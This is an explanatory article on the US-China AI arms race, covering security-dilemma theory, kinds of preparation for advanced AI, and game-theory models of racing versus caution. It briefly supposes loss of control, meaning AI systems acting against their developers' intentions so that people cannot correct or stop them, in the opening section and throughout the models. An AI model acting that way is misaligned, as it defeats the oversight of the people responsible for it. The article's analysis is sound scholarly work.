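# The AI arms race between the United States and its adversaries, and whether preparing early raises or lowers the risk

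## What an arms race is, and what preparing for advanced AI can mean

The artificial intelligence (AI) arms race is the competition between the United States and its rivals, above all China, to build the most capable AI and turn it into military power. In an arms race, rivals compete to build up military power, each partly in response to the other. Britain and Germany ran one in warships before 1914, and the United States and the Soviet Union ran another in nuclear missiles. Scholars dispute whether the AI rivalry fits this definition, since much of the investment is commercial. The fear behind the rivalry is less disputed. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University describes two powers that each dread falling behind and so keep spending more, at the risk that they "win the race but lose security".

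Russia and other states are far behind the United States and China in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. In both leading countries, the models are built by companies rather than ministries: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States, and firms such as Alibaba and Moonshot in China. A government that wants to speed up, slow down or inspect its country's AI has to work through firms that have their own competitors.

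Much of what both sides fear or hope for is AI that does not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly all domains, though since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for AI in general. Either could harm the country that builds it through loss of control, meaning that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. Either could also tempt a rival to attack before it is finished. A preventive attack uses force or sabotage to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, whereas a pre-emptive attack is made in the belief that the rival is about to attack.

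### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the central idea, the security dilemma, in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry about being attacked or dominated by the others. Even if none of them wants conquest, each gathers power to be safe, which makes the others feel less safe and leads them to prepare for the worst by gathering more power themselves.

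*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains when one state's efforts to protect itself push others to arm quickly and when they hardly do. A householder can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars, but states often lack such options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any rival's coast and cut off its trade. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary complained that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought he was half right, because the Germans knew that in any quarrel Britain could seize their colonies and stop their trade.

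Jervis thought the dilemma depends most on how much harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival did not. Only a state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. His example is the American argument over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the United States was secure enough to withstand a Soviet lead, while advocates held that if the Soviets got the bomb first, catastrophe was "all but certain". People are now having much the same argument about China and superintelligence, and it again depends on how much harm they think coming second would do.

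### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Game theorists often model the trap as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other side does. But the trap is worse in some periods than in others, and Jervis attributed much of the difference to two variables.

One factor is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which Jervis split into two questions. How much must a state spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that can attack? And with the forces each side already has, is it better to strike first? The spending ratio governs arms races. To illustrate his reasoning with invented numbers, suppose one side adds 100 units of arms and the other can restore its safety with 60. The first side then needs only 36 to respond, each later response is smaller still, and the two sides' additions level off at a combined 250 units. If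 restoring safety takes 120 units instead, each response is larger than the last, and the total keeps growing unless something outside this arithmetic stops it. The advantage of striking first matters most in a crisis. If the first strike would decide the war, a state that fears attack will strike first, just as a greedy one would.

The other variable is whether states can distinguish defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. Jervis's clearest example is nuclear missiles. A land-based missile can retaliate against cities, but it can also destroy the rival's missiles in their silos, so each new one is a threat whatever its owner intends. The submarine-launched missiles of the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were not the weapon used to hunt other submarines. If both sides relied on them, either could build any number without giving the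 other a military need to respond.

Crossing the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Postures look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must act like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close. | A dilemma exists, but both sides can be fairly safe. Most periods of history. |
| Postures look different | No dilemma, but aggression can pay. Peaceful states get some warning. | Doubly stable. Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood their weapons. |

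In Europe before 1914, beliefs about weapons mattered more than what the weapons could do. Both sides hurried because they thought that whoever moved first would gain an insurmountable advantage. When war came, trenches and machine guns instead gave the defence an overwhelming edge.

Nobody yet knows whether AI favours attack or defence. Qi worries that AI-assisted reconnaissance could let the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces, which would push the weaker side to use them early. That would favour attack, but it is a forecast, and such forecasts have a poor record. In 1978, Jervis himself could not say whether the anti-tank missiles of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war had given the advantage back to defence.

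AI does badly on the second variable, and there is less doubt about this. A model that finds flaws in software is as useful to an intruder as to the engineer who repairs them. A data centre that trains a medical model can also train a military one, and it looks the same from a satellite in either case.

In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis, Kot (2025) argues that what a foreign government infers from a country's technology also depends on how far private firms there must serve the state and how closely civilian and military industry are linked. Both have become harder to judge in China, where Xi Jinping has pushed to integrate civilian and military industry for national security. From the 1990s, the United States approved exports of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen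 the Chinese military. As American officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian buyers from military ones, the United States replaced this rule with restrictions on the whole country, which it extended to advanced chips and the equipment to make them in October 2022. Kot studies a single case, so the thesis cannot show that other rivalries work the same way, but the mechanism is plausible for this one.

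Washington described the 2022 controls as a measure against China's military. Xiao Qian (2025) of Tsinghua University writes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that Beijing instead sees such restrictions as an attempt to contain its AI development and deny it a legitimate right to technological progress. Xiao finds all of Herz's elements in the rivalry, including the lack of any authority with binding power over AI and self-protective measures that leave everybody less secure.

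### Two models, opposite advice

In a 1976 book, Jervis set out two answers to how a state should respond when its rival arms. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout from an MIT OpenCourseWare course on American foreign policy, compares them.

In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes its rival because it believes pressure will improve the rival's behaviour. The rival becomes frightened or offended and acts more aggressively. The first state decides that its pressure was too mild and adds more, until two countries with minor differences are close to war. The remedy is conciliation. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions because it believes they will improve the rival's behaviour, but the rival sees weakness and demands more. When the state finally draws a line, the rival thinks the warning is a bluff and crosses the line, so the remedy is to be firm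 from the start.

Suppose the United States tightens its chip controls and China responds by spending heavily on its own chips and larger training runs. If the spiral model is right, the controls frightened Beijing, and relaxing some of them would calm it. If the deterrence model is right, the spending reflects an ambition China already had, and relaxing the controls would encourage it. China's response is consistent with both models, so it isn't enough to determine whether the United States should relax the controls.

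The MIT handout lists four tests for choosing between them: whether the rival has larger aims than it declares (and knows it), whether its claims are legitimate, how strong it is, and whether the thing conceded is cumulative, so that gaining it increases the rival's power to take more. For AI, the tests don't give a clear answer. Two favour firmness, because China is strong and computing power is cumulative: chips sold today train models that a state can later use as leverage. The tests of aims and legitimacy depend on a reading of Chinese intentions, about which Americans disagree.

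History offers no safe default either. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, found that states had gone to war both after overestimating a rival's hostility and after underestimating it. The appeasers of the 1930s completely misread Hitler. When Jervis wrote, more than seventy years after 1914, it was still uncertain whether Britain had read Germany correctly before the war.

Better information could not clear up every spiral, though, because some do not arise from misunderstanding. The handout explains spirals by errors: wishful thinking about one's own conduct, patriotic schoolbooks, and a false belief that threatened states give in. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) instead treats the security dilemma as the rational foundation of the spiral model, so states that want only security and reason soundly can still end up competing. Qi goes further and doubts that the United States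 and China want only security. Each also hopes that the new technology will change the military balance in its favour. Such a rival combines features of the frightened state in the spiral model and the aggressor in the deterrence model, so advice written for either may fail.

### Preparing for capabilities that do not exist yet

Anticipatory preparation is what a state does now for AI capabilities that it expects later. Those capabilities may arrive soon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which a model succeeds with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original plot showed horizons doubling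 every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. The update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that would take people far longer and found some capabilities still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, although a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Progress is slower on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reported, for example, that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that models designed for them to be useful. Even so, AI is already speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), by the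 commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, summarises a separate METR assessment of Anthropic as finding that capabilities now advance about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, within a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the gain.

Governments can prepare for this in five quite different ways.

The most familiar way to prepare is to develop AI faster. A government might provide land and electricity for new data centres so that its companies can train larger models sooner. The American AI Action Plan, with its stated aim of "winning the AI race", is an example of this approach. Export controls can also widen a country's lead, by slowing its rival.

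Military adoption means putting AI into the armed forces. Qi describes both militaries exploring algorithms that combine intelligence from many sources and help commanders make decisions, and China aims to have basically modernised its forces by 2035. This is dangerous even without AGI, because ordinary software that shortens the time for a decision can turn an isolated incident into a confrontation before anyone understands what happened.

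Means of sabotage are tools for damaging a rival's AI programme. One example is hidden access to a data centre's control systems, which an intelligence agency gains in peacetime and could later use to ruin a training run. Jervis observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. Such access depends heavily on surprise, because an owner who discovers it will cut it off.

Protection means defending a country's own systems and society. It includes guarding a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and repairing the software of hospitals and power grids before attackers have better AI. Of the preparations in the AI rivalry, these come closest to being purely defensive, but protection can still worry other countries. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central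 Europe would feel "very differently about their foreign policies", since France could no longer march to their aid. The problem is more serious in nuclear strategy, because a state that could shield its cities from retaliation would be freer to attack. This was one reason for the treaty limiting missile defences.

Contingency planning with monitoring of rivals means deciding in advance what to do if, for example, a rival suddenly has a far stronger model, and collecting the intelligence that would reveal it. Qi proposes a crisis channel used only to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, local, spoofed or spreading. Monitoring is hard when companies guard their results. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers.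 Monitoring can also alarm the side being watched. Jervis noted that a navy may study how to hunt submarines only to learn whether its own are safe, but the same research threatens its rival's submarines.

These preparations may compete for the same money, but each has to be judged separately. Evidence that a rush to build data centres provokes a rival does not show that repairing hospital software would. A single preparation can also reduce one danger and increase another, as when faster development makes defeat less likely but loss of control more likely. The question is therefore which kinds of preparation raise or lower the chance of war, loss of control or defeat.

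## How rivalry can make a cautious state take risks: the formal models

A government can believe that hasty AI development may end in catastrophe and still decide to hurry. Since 2013, several groups of researchers have built simple game-theory models in which this happens. The models show what a government would have to believe for haste to be its best choice, and fairly small changes in those beliefs change whether haste is the best choice. The models aren't based on data, so they cannot predict what Washington or Beijing will do.

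### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster for everybody.

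A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival, from 0 to 1. A team with no enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

The upper limit on teams' capability, μ, determines how much capability matters relative to recklessness. A team that abandons every precaution adds one point to its score. That point seldom changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, it exceeds the largest possible gap in capability between teams.

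To find out how much safety the teams would give up, Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own. In one case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If one team then lowers its safety level s slightly, its chance of winning rises by 1/μ per unit of safety given up, and each win taken from a rival is worth s × e. But the team also adds danger to the races it would have won anyway, which are one in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), and if that figure exceeds 1, the teams take every precaution. With two teams, an enmity (e) of 1 and a capability ceiling (μ) of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race is equally likely to end in success or disaster.

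This changes when teams know how capable they are. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take risks because they know they cannot win otherwise. If all capabilities are public, the leader's margin over the runner-up decides the outcome. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.2. That would give the runner-up almost a one-in-five chance of success, whereas the leader's victory would be worth nothing to it. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its own safety level to 0.3. The runner-up would then have to drop every precaution to win, and would gain nothing by it. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

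The formulas give these chances of disaster in four sample cases.

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Total ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Armstrong and colleagues called this the "curse of too much information". Teams that are nearly level skimp on safety only if they know they are nearly level. Neither public nor private knowledge is always the more dangerous. In the third row, where enmity is moderate and skill counts for less, public knowledge is safer because some leaders learn that they are far enough ahead to be careful. Extra teams usually add danger, except when each team knows only its own capability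 and skill matters a great deal, because a less skilled team that takes risks is then less likely to beat many rivals.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the ignorance case was close to AI research in 2013, when people knew their own resources but had no idea how hard AI would be. It fits 2026 badly, because companies now publish test results for their new models and both governments can see roughly who leads. A government might conclude that it should hide its progress. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams should keep what they know secret when enmity or the importance of skill is high, but they added that secrecy makes it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

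### When luck helps to choose the winner

The curse depends partly on the rule that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up but has only two states and lets chance affect which one wins. A higher score only improves a state's odds, by an amount that depends on a quantity called decisiveness. A state that leads by a tenth of a point wins about 52 per cent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 73 per cent at 10 and over 99 per cent at 50.

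Danger mostly rises with decisiveness, since a state has little reason to cut corners if doing so barely improves its odds. Decisiveness also determines whether public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge, where each state knows only its own. When capabilities become public, some pairs of states learn that they are far apart and take fewer risks, while others learn that they are close and sharply cut their precautions. In the plotted example, public knowledge is more dangerous only above a decisiveness of about 6, where a lead of a tenth of a point wins roughly 65 per cent of the time. Below that, close rivals gain so little from cutting precautions that they quickly restore them, whereas states that know only their own capability adjust more slowly. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

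The paper's example of rising decisiveness is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists kept publishing results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast how long a bomb would take. They spent heavily and later went ahead with the first test, although some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits, but the United States had also entered the war by 1942, and the paper offers no way to separate the effect of war from that of greater certainty.

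Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology refines an existing one. If AGI comes from larger versions of today's training methods, it would be dangerous for Washington and Beijing to learn that they are level. Learning this would matter much less if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet.

In a version of the model where the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, both states cut safety further, because each bears all the lost speed from its own precautions but receives only part of the benefit. At maximum enmity, if neither state knows its own or its rival's capability and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, the safety level can fall by half.

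### One choice between caution and speed

Governments rarely adjust safety on a continuous scale. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reduced the decision to two options in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND. Each of two countries either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own.

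In the model, one country reaches AGI first and receives A. The other adopts the technology later and receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which covers loss of control, misuse and instability between great powers.

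Suppose a country expects its rival to be cautious. If it is cautious too, it can expect (A + B)/2. If it accelerates alone, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. The difference between the two is its gain from accelerating:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

The product (0.5 − x)(A − B) is the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. A state gains by accelerating if this product exceeds c.

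Now suppose the country expects its rival to accelerate. Both countries will bear c whatever the country does, so c doesn't affect its choice. Accelerating is better by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is always positive.

With made-up values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.3 for x, the product is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. Which of the two situations applies depends on whether c is above or below 1.6.

| The country | Its rival | Its payoff if c = 1 | Its payoff if c = 3 |
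|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerates | Cautious | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Cautious | Accelerates | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Accelerates | Accelerates | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whether its rival is cautious (6.6 versus 6) or accelerates (5 versus 3.4). Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both were cautious.

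With c at 3, the two countries face a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other. A country that expects its rival to be cautious prefers caution (a payoff of 6 rather than 4.6), and one that expects its rival to accelerate prefers to accelerate (3 rather than 1.4). Both outcomes are stable, so the countries can get stuck accelerating even though both would prefer mutual caution.

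Under these payoffs, a country should be cautious if the probability that its rival will be cautious exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 1.6/3, or about 53 per cent, at c = 3, and only 10 per cent at c = 16. A country that fears catastrophe more therefore needs less trust in its rival to choose caution, but caution is never the better choice for a country that is certain its rival will race.

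A common argument for racing is that if one side doesn't build AGI, the other will. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, challenges that argument and lets readers enter their own estimates, including the probability of doom. In the RAND model, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who puts c above the threshold. Such an estimate is not enough to end the race, because mutual acceleration is stable on both sides of the threshold. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries would also need common knowledge of the risks and a way to verify each other's pace.

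### Choosing again and again

AGI will probably not follow from a single decision, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each of many rounds. In any round, AGI does not arrive with probability p. Meanwhile, both countries earn returns from less advanced AI: C each if both are cautious, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone.

If each country has to fix its pace for good at the start, mutual caution is stable when

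((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

In the example with c at 1, the second bracket is 0.6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, the payoff per round from caution has to be only about 0.07 higher than from accelerating alone, but at 50 per cent it has to be 0.6 higher. This is not very encouraging, because a country that accelerates alone would probably have better AI products in the meantime and earn more from them than a cautious country would.

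Prospects improve if the countries can react to each other. Suppose each stays cautious until the other accelerates, and then accelerates for ever. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. With the terms rearranged, the RAND condition for caution to hold is

c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

If the returns from lesser AI are the same whatever the countries do, this condition simplifies to c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). With c at 1 and (0.5 − x)(A − B) at 1.6, caution holds as long as AGI has less than a 62.5 per cent chance of arriving in a single round. The same numbers that produced a prisoner's dilemma when the countries decided only once can therefore support lasting restraint when they decide repeatedly. A country that cheats improves its odds only until its rival responds, but the rival's retaliation leaves it exposed to c whenever AGI arrives.

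A round here is the time a rival needs to notice the cheating and respond. AGI is unlikely to arrive within a round that lasts a month, but it may well arrive within one that lasts three years. The model also holds p, the chance of reaching AGI, constant, although it presumably grows as research advances. Restraint could therefore fail as AGI gets close, and it might start to break down earlier if both sides foresee this.

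### A leader that pauses alone

In the RAND model, a country that stays cautious while its rival accelerates falls behind and gains no safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that feature and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it can be built safely.

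Their model has four variables. The capability gap is the leader's advantage over the laggard. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured relative to the benefit of a safe win, so C = 2 means catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. Technological uncertainty enters the equations as the reciprocal of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so an uncertainty of 0.1 equals a decisiveness of 10.

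Each state either pauses, at a safety level of 1, or races, at a safety level of 0.85. A racing state that wins therefore has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper bases this figure on surveys. In one, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction or permanent loss of control. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. The 15 per cent figure is not calculated from these answers, so it is best read as an assumption.

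The two states are in one of four "worlds", depending on the variables. The ranges of C below follow from the paper's equations if the winner takes everything and uncertainty is 0.1.

| World | Stable outcome | Range of C if the states are level | Range of C if the leader is 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
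| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In the subversion world, surprisingly, the leader can do better by pausing even if the laggard races. With C = 2 and a lead of 0.2, if both states race, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time and the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. Racing adds only 0.15 to a state's score, which is less than the lead, so a leader that pauses alone still wins 62 per cent of the time. Only a victory by the laggard is then dangerous, and the chance of catastrophe drops below 6 per cent. By the paper's measure, pausing is worth 0.51 to the leader and racing 0.45. The laggard still has reason to race, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent.

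Pausing alone can be rational in Roussel and colleagues' model but never in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, because the two make different assumptions about the source of the danger. Roussel and colleagues assume that the danger depends on the winner's precautions, so a careful state removes it from every race that it wins. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries are harmed once either accelerates, whoever wins. The first assumption is better if the worry is that the first superintelligence escapes control, because that depends on the winner's care. The second is better if the worry is that a reckless programme leaks dangerous models or provokes a war along the way, because the other country's caution cannot prevent the harm.

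The laggard may also be less eager than it looks in the Subversion world. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable holds back unless it catches up. A leader considering a pause would therefore need to judge its rival's hostility as well as the size of its lead.

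The paper's subtitle refers to a "moratorium", but its equations describe slow and careful development. In them, a state that pauses can still win, and somebody wins even if both pause. If the leader actually stopped, the laggard would use the time to close the gap, and a lead of 0.2 would not protect the leader for long. The equations are similarly limited on uncertainty over whether superintelligence is possible, which they represent only as a change that makes the odds more even. The case for careful development by a clear leader still holds, but the case for a complete halt would need a different model.

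Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is moving towards restraint because the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and they cite open letters, polls and the founding of government safety institutes. This evidence shows concern, but not how governments weigh a catastrophe against a victory, which is what C measures.

### Waiting for safety to catch up

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning that developers should slow down enough for safety research and institutions to keep up. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when self-interested developers would do this without a government forcing them to. It models two profit-maximising firms, and only a footnote suggests that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

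Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 for pausing to 1 for racing. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Development is safe while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the risk stays the same or grows as the firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

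Fudenberg and Koh compare two ways of behaving. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, firms that are level stay at the safety threshold, and a firm that is ahead may wait there while its rival catches up. Which of these can last depends on the level of risk, which they express as a single "effective hazard":

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable, because two firms that pace together give up more profit than the extra safety is worth.
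- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are stable. The firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and universal racing is not, because it pays a leader to slow down briefly even against a rival that never does.

In one illustration, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9. A leader that is only slightly ahead earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit if it waits at the threshold while its rival races on, and then resumes racing. If it never slows down, it earns 0.3448, which is 1.5 per cent more and enough to keep the race going.

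Faster safety research makes restraint more likely. If the risk above the threshold is constant and g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a much smaller danger is enough to sustain pacing. Unexpectedly, pacing together can also be stable between governments that care mainly about their relative position, even if the risk is small. An advance by both sides leaves neither better off, so α and β would be almost equal and the lower boundary close to zero. The obstacle would be trust, as in the coordination game. However, nobody has shown that profits in this model are a fair stand-in for national power.

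Pacing is harder when firms can hide their capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh assume that each firm develops models internally for a fixed time before deploying them, which is when its rival learns of them. A firm that secretly races during this delay builds a lead of (1 − g) times the delay, and keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing once it finds out. Pacing fails at any delay if the risk is low, and survives any delay if the risk is high enough. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if the delay is short. With the values from the illustration and a constant risk of 0.9, pacing breaks down once a secret racer could raise its profits by about 84 per cent before discovery. Outside evaluators who work inside the companies could shorten the delay, and Fudenberg and Koh give METR as an example.

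In a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (July 2026), Fudenberg and Koh reached a similar result for firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm gets only slow and unreliable news of the other, a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to follow in time, and racing until disaster becomes self-enforcing. If each firm thinks its rival is likely to be a fanatic that will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational.

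This is compatible with the curse of too much information because the papers deal with different kinds of knowledge. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* learn how strong their rivals are and then choose once. They can't reward restraint, so learning that a rival is close can only make them hurry. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn what their rivals are doing and can respond, which gives each a reason to show restraint. A government could therefore lower the danger by letting its rival see that it is going slowly, but raise it by showing that it has almost caught up. Revealing only the pace of a project is hard in practice, since an inspector who can confirm it will usually also learn how advanced the project is.

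### Racing for a prize that is not worth the risk

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the most pessimistic result. Two states decide when to deploy AGI, which works safely with probability π. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the AGI works safely, gains a prize V, while the other state gets little or nothing. If the AGI doesn't work safely, both suffer a disaster of size D.

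Suppose π is 0.5, I is 1 and D is 10. Given the risk of disaster, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is above 12. But a state that expects its rival to deploy faces the same risk of the same disaster if it waits, so D cancels out of its comparison and it prefers to deploy first whenever the prize exceeds 2. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region", where each state rushes into a bet with a negative expected value. Doubling D raises the upper end to 22 and leaves the lower end at 2.

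The same cancellation removes c from the RAND model when a rival is certain to accelerate. Tan assumes that certainty on the grounds that the race has already begun, so the result holds only as long as neither side can persuade the other that it would wait. The model is useful for describing a race in which trust has gone, but it gives little support to the idea that trust can't return.

Tan also lets the states hold differing beliefs, and the result is more troubling. Suppose a state thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent. Deploying first then seems to prevent some disasters. With D at 10, this benefit exactly offsets the cost of deployment, so the state would go first for a prize of any size. This "saviour premium" grows with the severity of the imagined disaster. Two governments could both reason this way if each considered itself the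 more responsible. Sharing the prize would help, because the pressure to go first disappears as the second state's share approaches one half.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), another RAND paper, adds sabotage. In its simplest game, the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotaging each other is the dominant outcome. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each makes the rivalry less stable, even repeated play, which helped in the other RAND model. Room for cooperation appears only when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and the spread of AGI to others.

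### What the models leave out

Apart from Tan's saviours, the states in these games mostly share the same beliefs about the danger. Suppose instead that the United States puts c at 3 and China puts it at 1, with the other RAND numbers unchanged. China then accelerates whatever the United States does. If the United States understands this, it expects a payoff of 3 for accelerating and 1.4 for caution, so it accelerates too. American alarm about AI therefore doesn't change the outcome unless China shares it. Even shared alarm wouldn't help if Americans didn't realize that China shared it, and the spirals of misunderstanding that Jervis described could begin this way.

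Each country is also a single decision-maker in these models, and Abraham and colleagues assume that its government, rather than its companies, sets the pace of development. A company's owners would collect much of the prize, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, so the company's estimate of c may well be below the country's. Roussel and colleagues point to elections as a further complication, because a president with a four-year term may discount dangers that would come after it.

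The number of competitors also matters, which two-player models cannot capture. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical number of firms above which all of them race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the chance of doom on one side of that number and lower it on the other. A subsidy for AI companies could therefore make AGI safer in a market with few firms and more dangerous in a crowded one, or the reverse.

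Abraham and colleagues barely model war. They include instability between great powers in c, as part of a lump sum, but no state in their model can attack another. The model is therefore little help in judging whether preparation would provoke a preventive attack.

Most of the models cover only one of the five kinds of preparation, faster development, but other kinds can change the models' inputs. In the RAND example, the temptation to race depends on the gap between first and second place, A − B, which was 8. If a country protected its power grid, hospitals and weapons so well that a rival's AGI could do it less harm, and B rose from 2 to 6, the threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. With c at 1, the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game, even though neither country had become more afraid of AI. Research that makes safe development faster has a similar effect because it raises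 x. With the original payoffs, raising x to 0.4 also lowers the threshold to 0.8.

The size of A − B depends on whether the first state to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and experts disagree about that. The cost c is even harder to estimate, because it has to be in the same units as the prize. A government would have to decide how many years of American or Chinese dominance are worth a 1 per cent chance of permanently losing control of AI, and that judgement is an input to the models.

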